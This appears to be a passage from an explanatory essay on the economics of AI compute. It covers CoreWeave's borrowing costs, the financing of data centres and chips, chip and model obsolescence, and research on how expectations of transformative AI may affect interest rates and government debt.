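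Google's promise takes effect for each building only when its lease begins, so until then lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction. That may be why they charge more than the senior lenders to Anthropic's chip company, even though buildings last longer than chips.

Nvidia has proposed another kind of support. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) reports that Nvidia has lined up six financial firms to provide more than $500 billion for its customers' projects. In some cases Nvidia may also support the residual value (what the equipment is worth at the end of the loan) for up to 25% of a project. If that meant a promise to pay $250 million after five years for chips that cost $1 billion, the borrower's yearly payment at 7% would fall from $244 million to about $200 million, a much bigger saving than Broadcom's backstop gives Anthropic. But Nvidia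 would have to pay out when old chips were worth little, which is probably also when its sales of new chips would be weak.

### CoreWeave's borrowing costs

Lenders have lost confidence in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them to AI developers. Its credit rating is below investment grade, or "junk". In June 2026 it sold bonds that pay 9.625% a year, and by mid-October investors were demanding almost 15% to hold them, according to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026). A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) put the yields on some of its bonds at 15 to 16%. The average for junk bonds was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

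These yields don't change what CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. One such bond, due in 2031, pays 9% a year on its face value. In late November its price fell to 76.6 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price earns nearly 12% a year from the interest alone, and gains another 23.4 cents on the dollar if CoreWeave repays the bond in full. Ehsan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* that the yield, which combines the two, reached 18% the day after the bond fell to that price. That yield is a good guide to what CoreWeave would have to pay on new bonds of the same kind.

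CoreWeave pays about 7% on a new loan, which it completed in December to buy chips for Meta. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) gives the final terms as $4.35 billion for six years, at three percentage points above a benchmark rate. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion. CoreWeave's older debt cost more, averaging 7.9% at the end of September, and 虎嗅网 reports that some of its early chip loans cost as much as 15%.

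Within about a week, investors wanted an 18% yield to hold one of CoreWeave's bonds and competed to lend to the company at roughly 7%. The new loan has an investment-grade rating because Meta has contracted to rent the chips, and lenders can seize them if CoreWeave fails to pay. Holders of the ordinary bonds have no such collateral.

| Debt | Rate or yield | What protects the lender |
|---|---|---|
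| Anthropic's chips, senior tranche | 5.75% | Lease, racks and Broadcom's backstop |
| CoreWeave's chips for Meta | About 7% | Meta's contract and the chips |
| Lake Mariner buildings | 7.75% | Rent, buildings and Google's backstop |
| Anthropic's chips, junior tranche | 8.5% | Lease and racks, after senior lenders |
| Virginia data centre leased to CoreWeave | 9.25% | CoreWeave's rent and the building |
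| CoreWeave's ordinary bond due 2031 | 18% | CoreWeave's promise to pay |

Having Meta as the customer doesn't remove all of the lender's risk. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *CoreWeave* that in the contracts CoreWeave has filed, a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power. If a data centre opens late, the lender can't simply demand payment from Meta.

Lenders had been far more generous in the spring. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March at 2.25 points above the benchmark, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), though that loan was backed by stronger contracts than its August loan. In April, strong demand let the company increase a sale of bonds and convertible securities by $1 billion, The Information reported. By November, CoreWeave had ruled out new unsecured debt for the time being, according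 to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026).

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Revenue rose 42% from the second quarter to the third while net interest rose 32%, but this wasn't enough to reassure the company's bondholders. The loss still widened from $626 million to $709 million, because interest took 23% of revenue and CoreWeave's other costs were rising too.

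A borrower that needs new loans has to pay the interest rate the market sets, even if the market underestimates its prospects. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff in October that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and he may be right about CoreWeave's prospects. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, quote an analyst who worries about debt that borrowers will have to refinance "at punishingly high rates".

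The Virginia data centre shows how this could happen. Its owners sold $1.1 billion of five-year bonds in September 2026 at a yield of 9.25%, about 2.7 points above the average for similarly rated debt, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (2026). CoreWeave has agreed to pay $2.94 billion over fifteen years, an average of $196 million a year, which is nearly twice the interest. But the site won't open until 2027 or 2028, so the rent collected before the bonds fall due will total less than $1.1 billion, and the owners will need a new loan to repay the bonds. At 15%, interest on $1.1 billion would take $165 million of the yearly rent, and at 18% it would take all the rent.

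### The yearly bill for a gigawatt

Suppose an owner borrows the full $41 billion for a gigawatt data centre and repays it in equal yearly payments, with the share for the buildings and power supply spread over twenty years. The table gives the total yearly payment for different chip lives. At 7% interest, $1.2 billion of each payment is for the buildings.

| Interest rate | Chips last 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
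|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 billion | $7.7 billion | $6.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 7% | $11.9 billion | $9.5 billion | $8.1 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 15% | $14.3 billion | $11.9 billion | $10.4 billion | $9.5 billion |

With chips that last five years, raising the interest rate from 7% to 15% adds $2.4 billion a year. Keeping the rate at 7% but shortening the chips' life to three years adds $3.8 billion. Even with an interest-free loan, three-year chips cost $10 billion a year, nearly as much as five-year chips at 15%. A company concerned about its loans therefore has more reason to worry about its chips becoming obsolete than about interest.

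The owner also has running costs. A gigawatt used all year is 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $0.6 billion at 7 cents each. With staff, repairs and insurance included, about $1 billion a year seems reasonable. That brings the yearly total to about $9.1 billion at 7%, $11.4 billion at 15%, and $12.9 billion at 7% if the chips last three years.

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt from 2023 to 2025. In the most favourable of these three cases, that leaves $0.9 billion for everything else the company does, including paying its researchers. In the other two, it doesn't cover the cost of the data centre. At Anthropic's roughly $13 billion per gigawatt in July 2026, revenue would cover the cost in all three cases, but with almost nothing left if the chips last only three years.

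The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its older data centres cost less than $41 billion per gigawatt and new chips do more work with the same power. CoreWeave offers a more direct test, since it makes its money by renting out chips. It expects to end 2026 with more than 1.85 gigawatts in use and annualised revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). If it meets these targets, its revenue will be about $11 billion per gigawatt, which would more than cover the $9.1 billion needed at 7% but fall slightly short at 15%.

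For revenue to reach $9.1 billion a year, each of the 421,000 chips has to earn about $2.45 every hour. CoreWeave's target works out at about $3 per chip-hour. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of a rack at $4 million, so a rack would have to rent for more than $6 per chip-hour to earn back its price in a year. On-demand rents in 2026 were at least that high. Customers that sign multi-year contracts evidently pay much less, and lenders rely on those contracts.

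### When rents fall

These sums assume that the chips earn the same amount every year. If better chips push down the rent on old ones, so that the income from $1 billion of chips falls by 30% a year for five years, recovering the cost at 7% takes this much in the first year:

$1 billion × (0.07 + 0.30) / (1 − (0.70 / 1.07)^5) ≈ $420 million

For a gigawatt, the first year's revenue would have to be about $14 billion, including the buildings and running costs.

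A 30% annual fall in rents isn't an extreme assumption. Rents on old chips would have fallen by about a third each year from 2023 to 2025 if they had followed the cost of a given amount of computing on new chips. A gigawatt of capacity that earns $10 billion in its first year has about $7.8 billion left to pay for the chips after running costs and buildings. That amount can shrink by only about 7% a year if the chips are to be paid off. If first-year revenue is $11 billion, the amount left can shrink by about 13% a year.

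Falling rents also make it harder to repay a loan in equal instalments. In the example, the chips earn $420 million in the first year, $294 million in the second and $206 million in the third. The third year's income doesn't cover the loan payment of $244 million, so the owner needs to have saved some of the earlier income. CoreWeave's August loan requires the borrower's cash to be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, according to The Energy Mag. If the owner had borrowed the full $1 billion, it would fall below that ratio in the second year, so lenders would notice the problem before income fell below the payments.

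A long contract protects the lender from falling chip rents, as long as the customer pays. Meta's contract fixes what CoreWeave earns from the chips, so Meta bears the loss if chips later become cheaper to rent. PREA Quarterly warns, however, that chips may lose value faster than their leases run down. The customer may then be paying far more than the market rent, which gives it a strong reason to renegotiate. If the lender seizes the chips, they may be worth much less than the debt.

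### How long the chips keep earning

In 2026, old chips kept their value better than this arithmetic suggests. Intrator said in August that even CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, while prices for the newest ones were "setting new highs" (Fortune (2026)). Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar claim in May about chips four and five years old. Both men have an interest in saying so, but the shortage of computing power that year makes their claims believable.

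If they are right, lenders who financed chips in 2022 did well. It's less clear that lenders in 2026 will. Buyers now pay more because chips are scarce, but the loans run into the early 2030s, and supply may have caught up with demand by then. A chip can lose much of its rental income soon after a shortage ends, even though it works as well as before.

Old chips will probably stay in use for a long time if there is room for them. Running a gigawatt of chips costs roughly $1 billion a year, so an owner who has already paid for them could keep them running even if rent fell by 90%. But repaying the loan takes much more income than keeping the chips running. And where electricity is scarce, an owner may replace old chips that are still profitable to run if new ones would earn several times as much from the same gigawatt.

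The chip lifetime used in a company's accounts is an estimate. For a one-gigawatt data centre with $28 billion of equipment, a six-year life, which some large technology companies use, gives annual depreciation of $4.7 billion, while a three-year life gives $9.3 billion. Choosing the longer life raises yearly profit by $4.6 billion at first but brings in no more cash. If the chips then become obsolete after three years, the company has to write off the remaining $14 billion.

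### Models that lose their customers

A developer that rents chips has a second asset that loses value, the model it runs on them. Customers leave when a better model appears, even though the old one works as well as it did at launch. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, a leading model loses half its share of the market's revenue within twelve weeks, starting from about a month after launch, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share.

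How quickly a leading model loses its share of use depends on the type of work. The share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, and it doesn't fall at all in translation. Programming makes up half of the marketplace's classified use, so it shortens the average halving time.

A model whose market share collapses can keep its income only if the market grows about as fast as customers leave. The typical leading model's revenue fell only 8% in a year because the marketplace was growing so fast. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would have fallen 67 to 78% if the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers did.

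Lenders who finance chips can recover little from an old model, but they don't need to, because the same chips can run its successor. But the developer renting the chips needs new models to keep paying the rent. Developers typically stop serving a model after sixteen months, so a five-year chip lease spans almost four generations of models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a seventh to a quarter of what developers spend on new versions adds to the total value of their models. The rest replaces value that older versions have lost.

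Zhang and colleagues estimate that a particular version of a model loses 96% of its value a year, while the know-how a developer carries into the next version loses roughly 40 to 50%. The slower rate helps Anthropic and OpenAI if most of their research spending builds know-how, but no developer publishes the split. Even know-how that loses 40% a year keeps only about 8% of its original value by the end of a five-year chip lease. A developer that stopped training to save money would still owe rent on its chips, and within months its models would be worth much less.

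## Whether interest rates would stay below growth

The payments for a gigawatt assumed an interest rate of 7% or 15%, whatever happened to the rest of the economy. Economists object that interest isn't a fixed hurdle for a fast-growing industry to clear. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save, borrowers would have to offer them more, and interest rates would rise along with growth. Economists call the standard formula for this the Ramsey rule:

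r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is impatience, and θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who spends twice as much as before values an extra dollar half as much.

Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. A saver who spends $100 this year and expects to spend $102 next year will lend at about 3%. If she expects to spend $115 instead, she will want about 16%, because extra money will be worth less to her by then. These rates depend heavily on θ.

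| Expected growth | Rate if θ is 0.5 | Rate if θ is 1 | Rate if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 15% | 8.5% | 16% | 31% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The interest rate can stay below the economy's growth rate only if θ is less than 1; otherwise it is always higher.

But g is the growth of the whole economy, and AI revenue can grow much faster than the economy does. While AI is a small part of the economy, its revenue can triple in a year when consumption grows by 2% and interest rates hardly move. The borrowers' plan therefore works best before AI has changed the economy much, or at least before savers expect it to.

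If expected growth rose from 2% to 15% and θ were 1, a company that now borrows at 7% would pay about 20%, assuming inflation and the charge for risk stayed the same. The yearly payment on a gigawatt data centre with five-year chips would rise from $8.1 billion to about $12 billion. A company whose revenue was tripling could probably afford that, but most other borrowers could not.

### What bond investors seem to expect

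Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) reverse this logic in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (they later replaced "asset pricing" with "real interest rates"), using interest rates to infer what investors expect from AI. They assume that AI could raise world growth to 30% a year if it goes well, which would put real rates at about 31%. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because nobody would save for a future they didn't expect to see. Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

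The evidence comes from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If θ is 0.53, growth of 15% would bring an interest rate of about 9%, well below growth.

That would help AI borrowers, but this estimate is limited evidence for it. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, and expected growth was nowhere near 15% in any country in the data. Chow and colleagues don't put much weight on the exact figure, and in the 2023 draft they hadn't finished a test that might have separated cause from correlation.

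Real rates also seem to predict growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The American ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, which by this pattern implied growth of about 2.6% a year. In the January 2023 forum post that led to the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low too, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it.

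A reply on the same forum, *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, questions whether informed investors could correct such a mistake. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) An investor who is sure that AI will soon bring extinction or vast wealth gains little from a bet that pays out when money no longer matters. She could profit if rates rose earlier, but then she would be betting on when other people will notice. For rates to move, tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to start spending more, so the reply treats interest rates as roughly a measure of upper-middle-class opinion.

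One commenter answers that investors who expect powerful AI soon bet on it by buying AI shares, because the returns are better. Some also like cheap 30-year mortgages, which benefit the borrower if rates rise. The commenter adds that most bond investors don't expect explosive growth.

The reply weakens the case for using the bond market to predict when transformative AI will arrive. But it matters less to a company that wants a loan, because rates will stay low until savers change their expectations, whether or not those expectations are right.

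The reply also gives two reasons to doubt the historical evidence. Growth and interest rates both drifted down over several decades, so the many observations may be little more than two falling trends. Plentiful investment opportunities could also raise both growth and interest rates without any change in how much people want to save.

In some cases, faster growth also wouldn't raise rates much. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, and Chow and colleagues discuss an example in which growth brings new goods that people badly want. An extra dollar may then be worth as much to people after they become richer as it was before. The same holds if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours'.

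Uncertainty lowers rates too, because people save in case things go badly. In a simple model the formula becomes

r = ρ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × variance of growth

If investors expect 15% growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by 2 percentage points when θ is 1 and by 8 when θ is 2.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The Ramsey rule would predict a rise in yields if these releases had raised expected growth.

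To check whether the fall was due to chance, they compared the release dates with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, a fall this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Over 30 days on each side, it would happen about 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

They then split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people predict when general AI will arrive. Nearly all of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases after which forecasters moved that date closer. Yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases.

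In the simplest model, with θ at 2, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 years. It would be strange for investors to become that much more pessimistic about growth as AI improved, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich shareholders while holders of safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. It might enrich people who save most of what they gain. Or it might improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, though the price of insurance against a US default did not clearly change.

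The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives, and the expectation of its arrival is enough to raise rates. Andrews and Farboodi cite his 2026 model, in which the gains go to people who own risky assets and rates fall.

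The bond result may also depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release. With open and closed models combined, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Nvidia's share price also showed no clear reaction in Andrews and Farboodi's data, which is odd because news that changes the outlook for the whole economy should affect the main seller of AI chips.

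There is little sign so far that AI news has raised government borrowing costs. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI could raise long-run growth but lower interest rates for some years, because people save more when they are uncertain.

### Caballero's boom

In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2025, revised May 2026), MIT economist Ricardo Caballero presents a model in which interest rates start high and fall later. A factory with a fixed number of workers gains less and less from each additional machine. But in his model, AI equipment does workers' tasks, so buying more of it is like hiring more workers to use the other machines. The return on capital therefore stays flat as companies add AI, until they run into a limit such as a shortage of data.

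Income meanwhile shifts from workers to the owners of capital. In the model, owners save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, partly because they enjoy being wealthy. The interest rate is

R = ρ + growth of owners' consumption − b × owners' consumption

where b measures how much they enjoy wealth for its own sake. This is the Ramsey rule with θ at 1 and an extra term. Early in a boom, owners expect their consumption to grow, which keeps the rate high. Later that growth slows while their wealth is much larger, so the extra term dominates and the rate falls sharply.

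The model can settle with either little capital, no AI and high interest, or a lot of AI and low interest. In a simplified example, AI equipment earns 15% of its cost each year and loses 10% to depreciation. If interest is 7%, the equipment has to earn 17% to cover interest and depreciation, so nobody builds. If everyone has already built and owners' savings have pushed interest down to 3%, it only has to earn 13%, so building was worthwhile.

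Investors who expect the second outcome will pay more for existing AI capital than it costs to build. That makes building profitable even while interest rates are high, and the building eventually brings about the low rates they expected, so their high valuations are rational. This works only if companies build at a moderate speed. If they could expand instantly, prices would never rise above building costs, and if they expanded too slowly, the economy would never reach the second outcome.

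The boom can still collapse without any change in the technology. If investors start to doubt that others will keep building, they pay less for AI capital, and companies stop adding to it. Income then never shifts far enough to lower interest rates, so the investors' pessimism is also self-fulfilling.

Confidence can't produce the good outcome if costs are too high. In the example, if better chips raise depreciation from 10% to 14%, the equipment has to earn 17% even with interest at 3%, and the good outcome is no longer possible. A four-point rise in the rate lenders charge AI companies has the same effect, and large government deficits can too, because they use up savings. If the equipment earned 18%, building would be profitable from the start and the boom wouldn't depend on confidence.

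For real data centres, obsolescence is again the larger risk, because shortening a chip's life from five years to three adds 13 percentage points to its yearly depreciation.

Caballero calls this "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's valuations are fully rational. The model leaves out risk and assumes that workers own nothing and spend everything they earn. Even if he is right, companies that borrow early in the boom pay high rates, and rates may not fall until after their five-year loans are due.

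### The size of the economy

Spending on compute can't outgrow the economy forever. Amodei expects the industry to build about 300 gigawatts in 2029, each costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year, or $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in total. If construction kept tripling at the same cost per gigawatt, the capacity built in 2030 alone would cost $9 trillion to $13.5 trillion a year.

| Year | Gigawatts built that year | Yearly cost of that capacity |
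|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 300 | $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion |
| 2030 | 900 | $9 trillion to $13.5 trillion |
| 2031 | 2,700 | $27 trillion to $40.5 trillion |

The whole United States economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and the table leaves out everything the industry built in earlier years.

Amodei accepts this limit. He told Dwarkesh Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20% a year, but that the economy wouldn't triple every year along with compute. If compute ever became most of what the economy produced, compute's growth would have to slow to the economy's rate.

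Faster economic growth would barely delay this. Suppose spending on compute is 10% of the economy and triples every year. If the economy grows by 2% a year, spending on compute equals the whole economy after about 2.1 years. If the economy grows by 15% a year, it takes about 2.4 years, or about three months longer. If compute spending grew double exponentially, it would reach the limit sooner.

Growth may slow well before then because factories can't make enough equipment. The chip analyst Dylan Patel puts the capacity added worldwide at about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. His figure for 2026 is at least twice Amodei's, but his figures grow by 67% in 2027 and 40% in 2028, while Amodei's total triples each year.

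Once AI spending can grow only as fast as the economy, the Ramsey rule applies to it directly. With θ at 1, interest would be slightly above growth, so borrowers would lose the gap they hope to profit from just as AI came to dominate the economy. Computing power could still grow faster than spending. If spending grew 15% a year and chips kept improving by 49% a year per dollar, computing power would grow by about 71% a year, but borrowers would still have to repay their loans in dollars.

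### Whether AI borrowing is raising rates

Dylan Patel expects AI companies and their suppliers to spend about $11 trillion on infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, and to borrow $5 trillion of it. That borrowing averages about $0.8 trillion a year, compared with roughly $2 trillion a year for the US government. It would probably be higher in the later years, because the companies paid for most of the early spending with their own cash.

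Borrowing by AI companies could raise rates even if nobody expected faster growth, because they would be competing with everyone else for the same savings. Patel notes that Meta recently borrowed at 5 to 6%, and guesses that large technology companies would be willing to pay 8% because they expect to earn so much from the compute. He thinks other borrowers would then also have to pay about 2.5 percentage points more.

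That last step doesn't necessarily follow. Lenders can charge AI companies more because they worry about those companies in particular, and this seems to have happened in autumn 2026. In October, investors wanted almost 15% on CoreWeave's bonds, while the average junk bond yielded 8.41%. If AI borrowing had used up the available savings, other risky companies should have been paying much more too.

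Rates in general were still fairly low. CoreWeave's December loan charged about 7%, three points above its benchmark, so short-term dollar rates were around 4% before adjusting for inflation. The US government borrows more cheaply than Meta, so it must have been paying less than 5 to 6% on comparable debt. These rates were far below the 16% real rate that 15% growth would imply if θ were 1. According to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates yet.

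Central banks may struggle to tell when that changes. *AI and the global economy*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the AI investment boom as large and increasingly financed with debt. It says AI affects both demand and supply, which makes it harder to judge what interest rates should be. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model with several scenarios. In one of the milder ones, AI grows from about 3% to 8% of the economy by 2030 and interest rates rise only moderately.

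### Governments that miss the boom

The two Patels also discussed whether AI could cause a wave of government defaults. The US government spends about 20% of its tax revenue on interest. Dwarkesh Patel calculates that if rates rose by one percentage point, that share would reach 25% within about five years, as the government refinanced old debt at the new rate. If rates rose by five points, it would pass 40%, or 60% including the new debt the government would take on in the meantime.

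These figures leave out growth in tax revenue, which could make a large difference. A country's debt as a share of its income changes roughly like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + new borrowing other than for interest

If the interest rate and the growth rate both rise by five points, the debt is about as easy to carry as before. In 2005, Kling hoped that growth would shrink America's debts, which therefore depended on interest rates rising by less than growth.

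A country that pays the higher interest rate without getting the growth is in a much worse position. Suppose its debt is 80% of its yearly income and it borrows only to pay interest. If its growth and interest rate are both 3%, its debt stays at 80% of income. If the AI boom elsewhere raises its interest rate to 8% while its growth stays at 3%, its debt reaches almost 130% of income in ten years.

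Dwarkesh Patel names Pakistan and Nigeria as countries at risk, because they have a lot of debt, collect little tax and have to refinance often. He credits Halperin with the comparison to the 1980s, when the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation. About 40 countries, most of them in Latin America, defaulted in that decade. A rise in rates caused by AI would probably be slower, which would give governments more time to adjust, but they would still have to refinance their debt at higher rates.

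He thinks the United States would cope because it could tax its data centres. But taxes on wages and personal income provide over 80% of federal revenue, and taxes on company profits provide less than 10%. If AI moved income from workers to companies, the government might have to change its tax system before the growth helped much with its interest payments.
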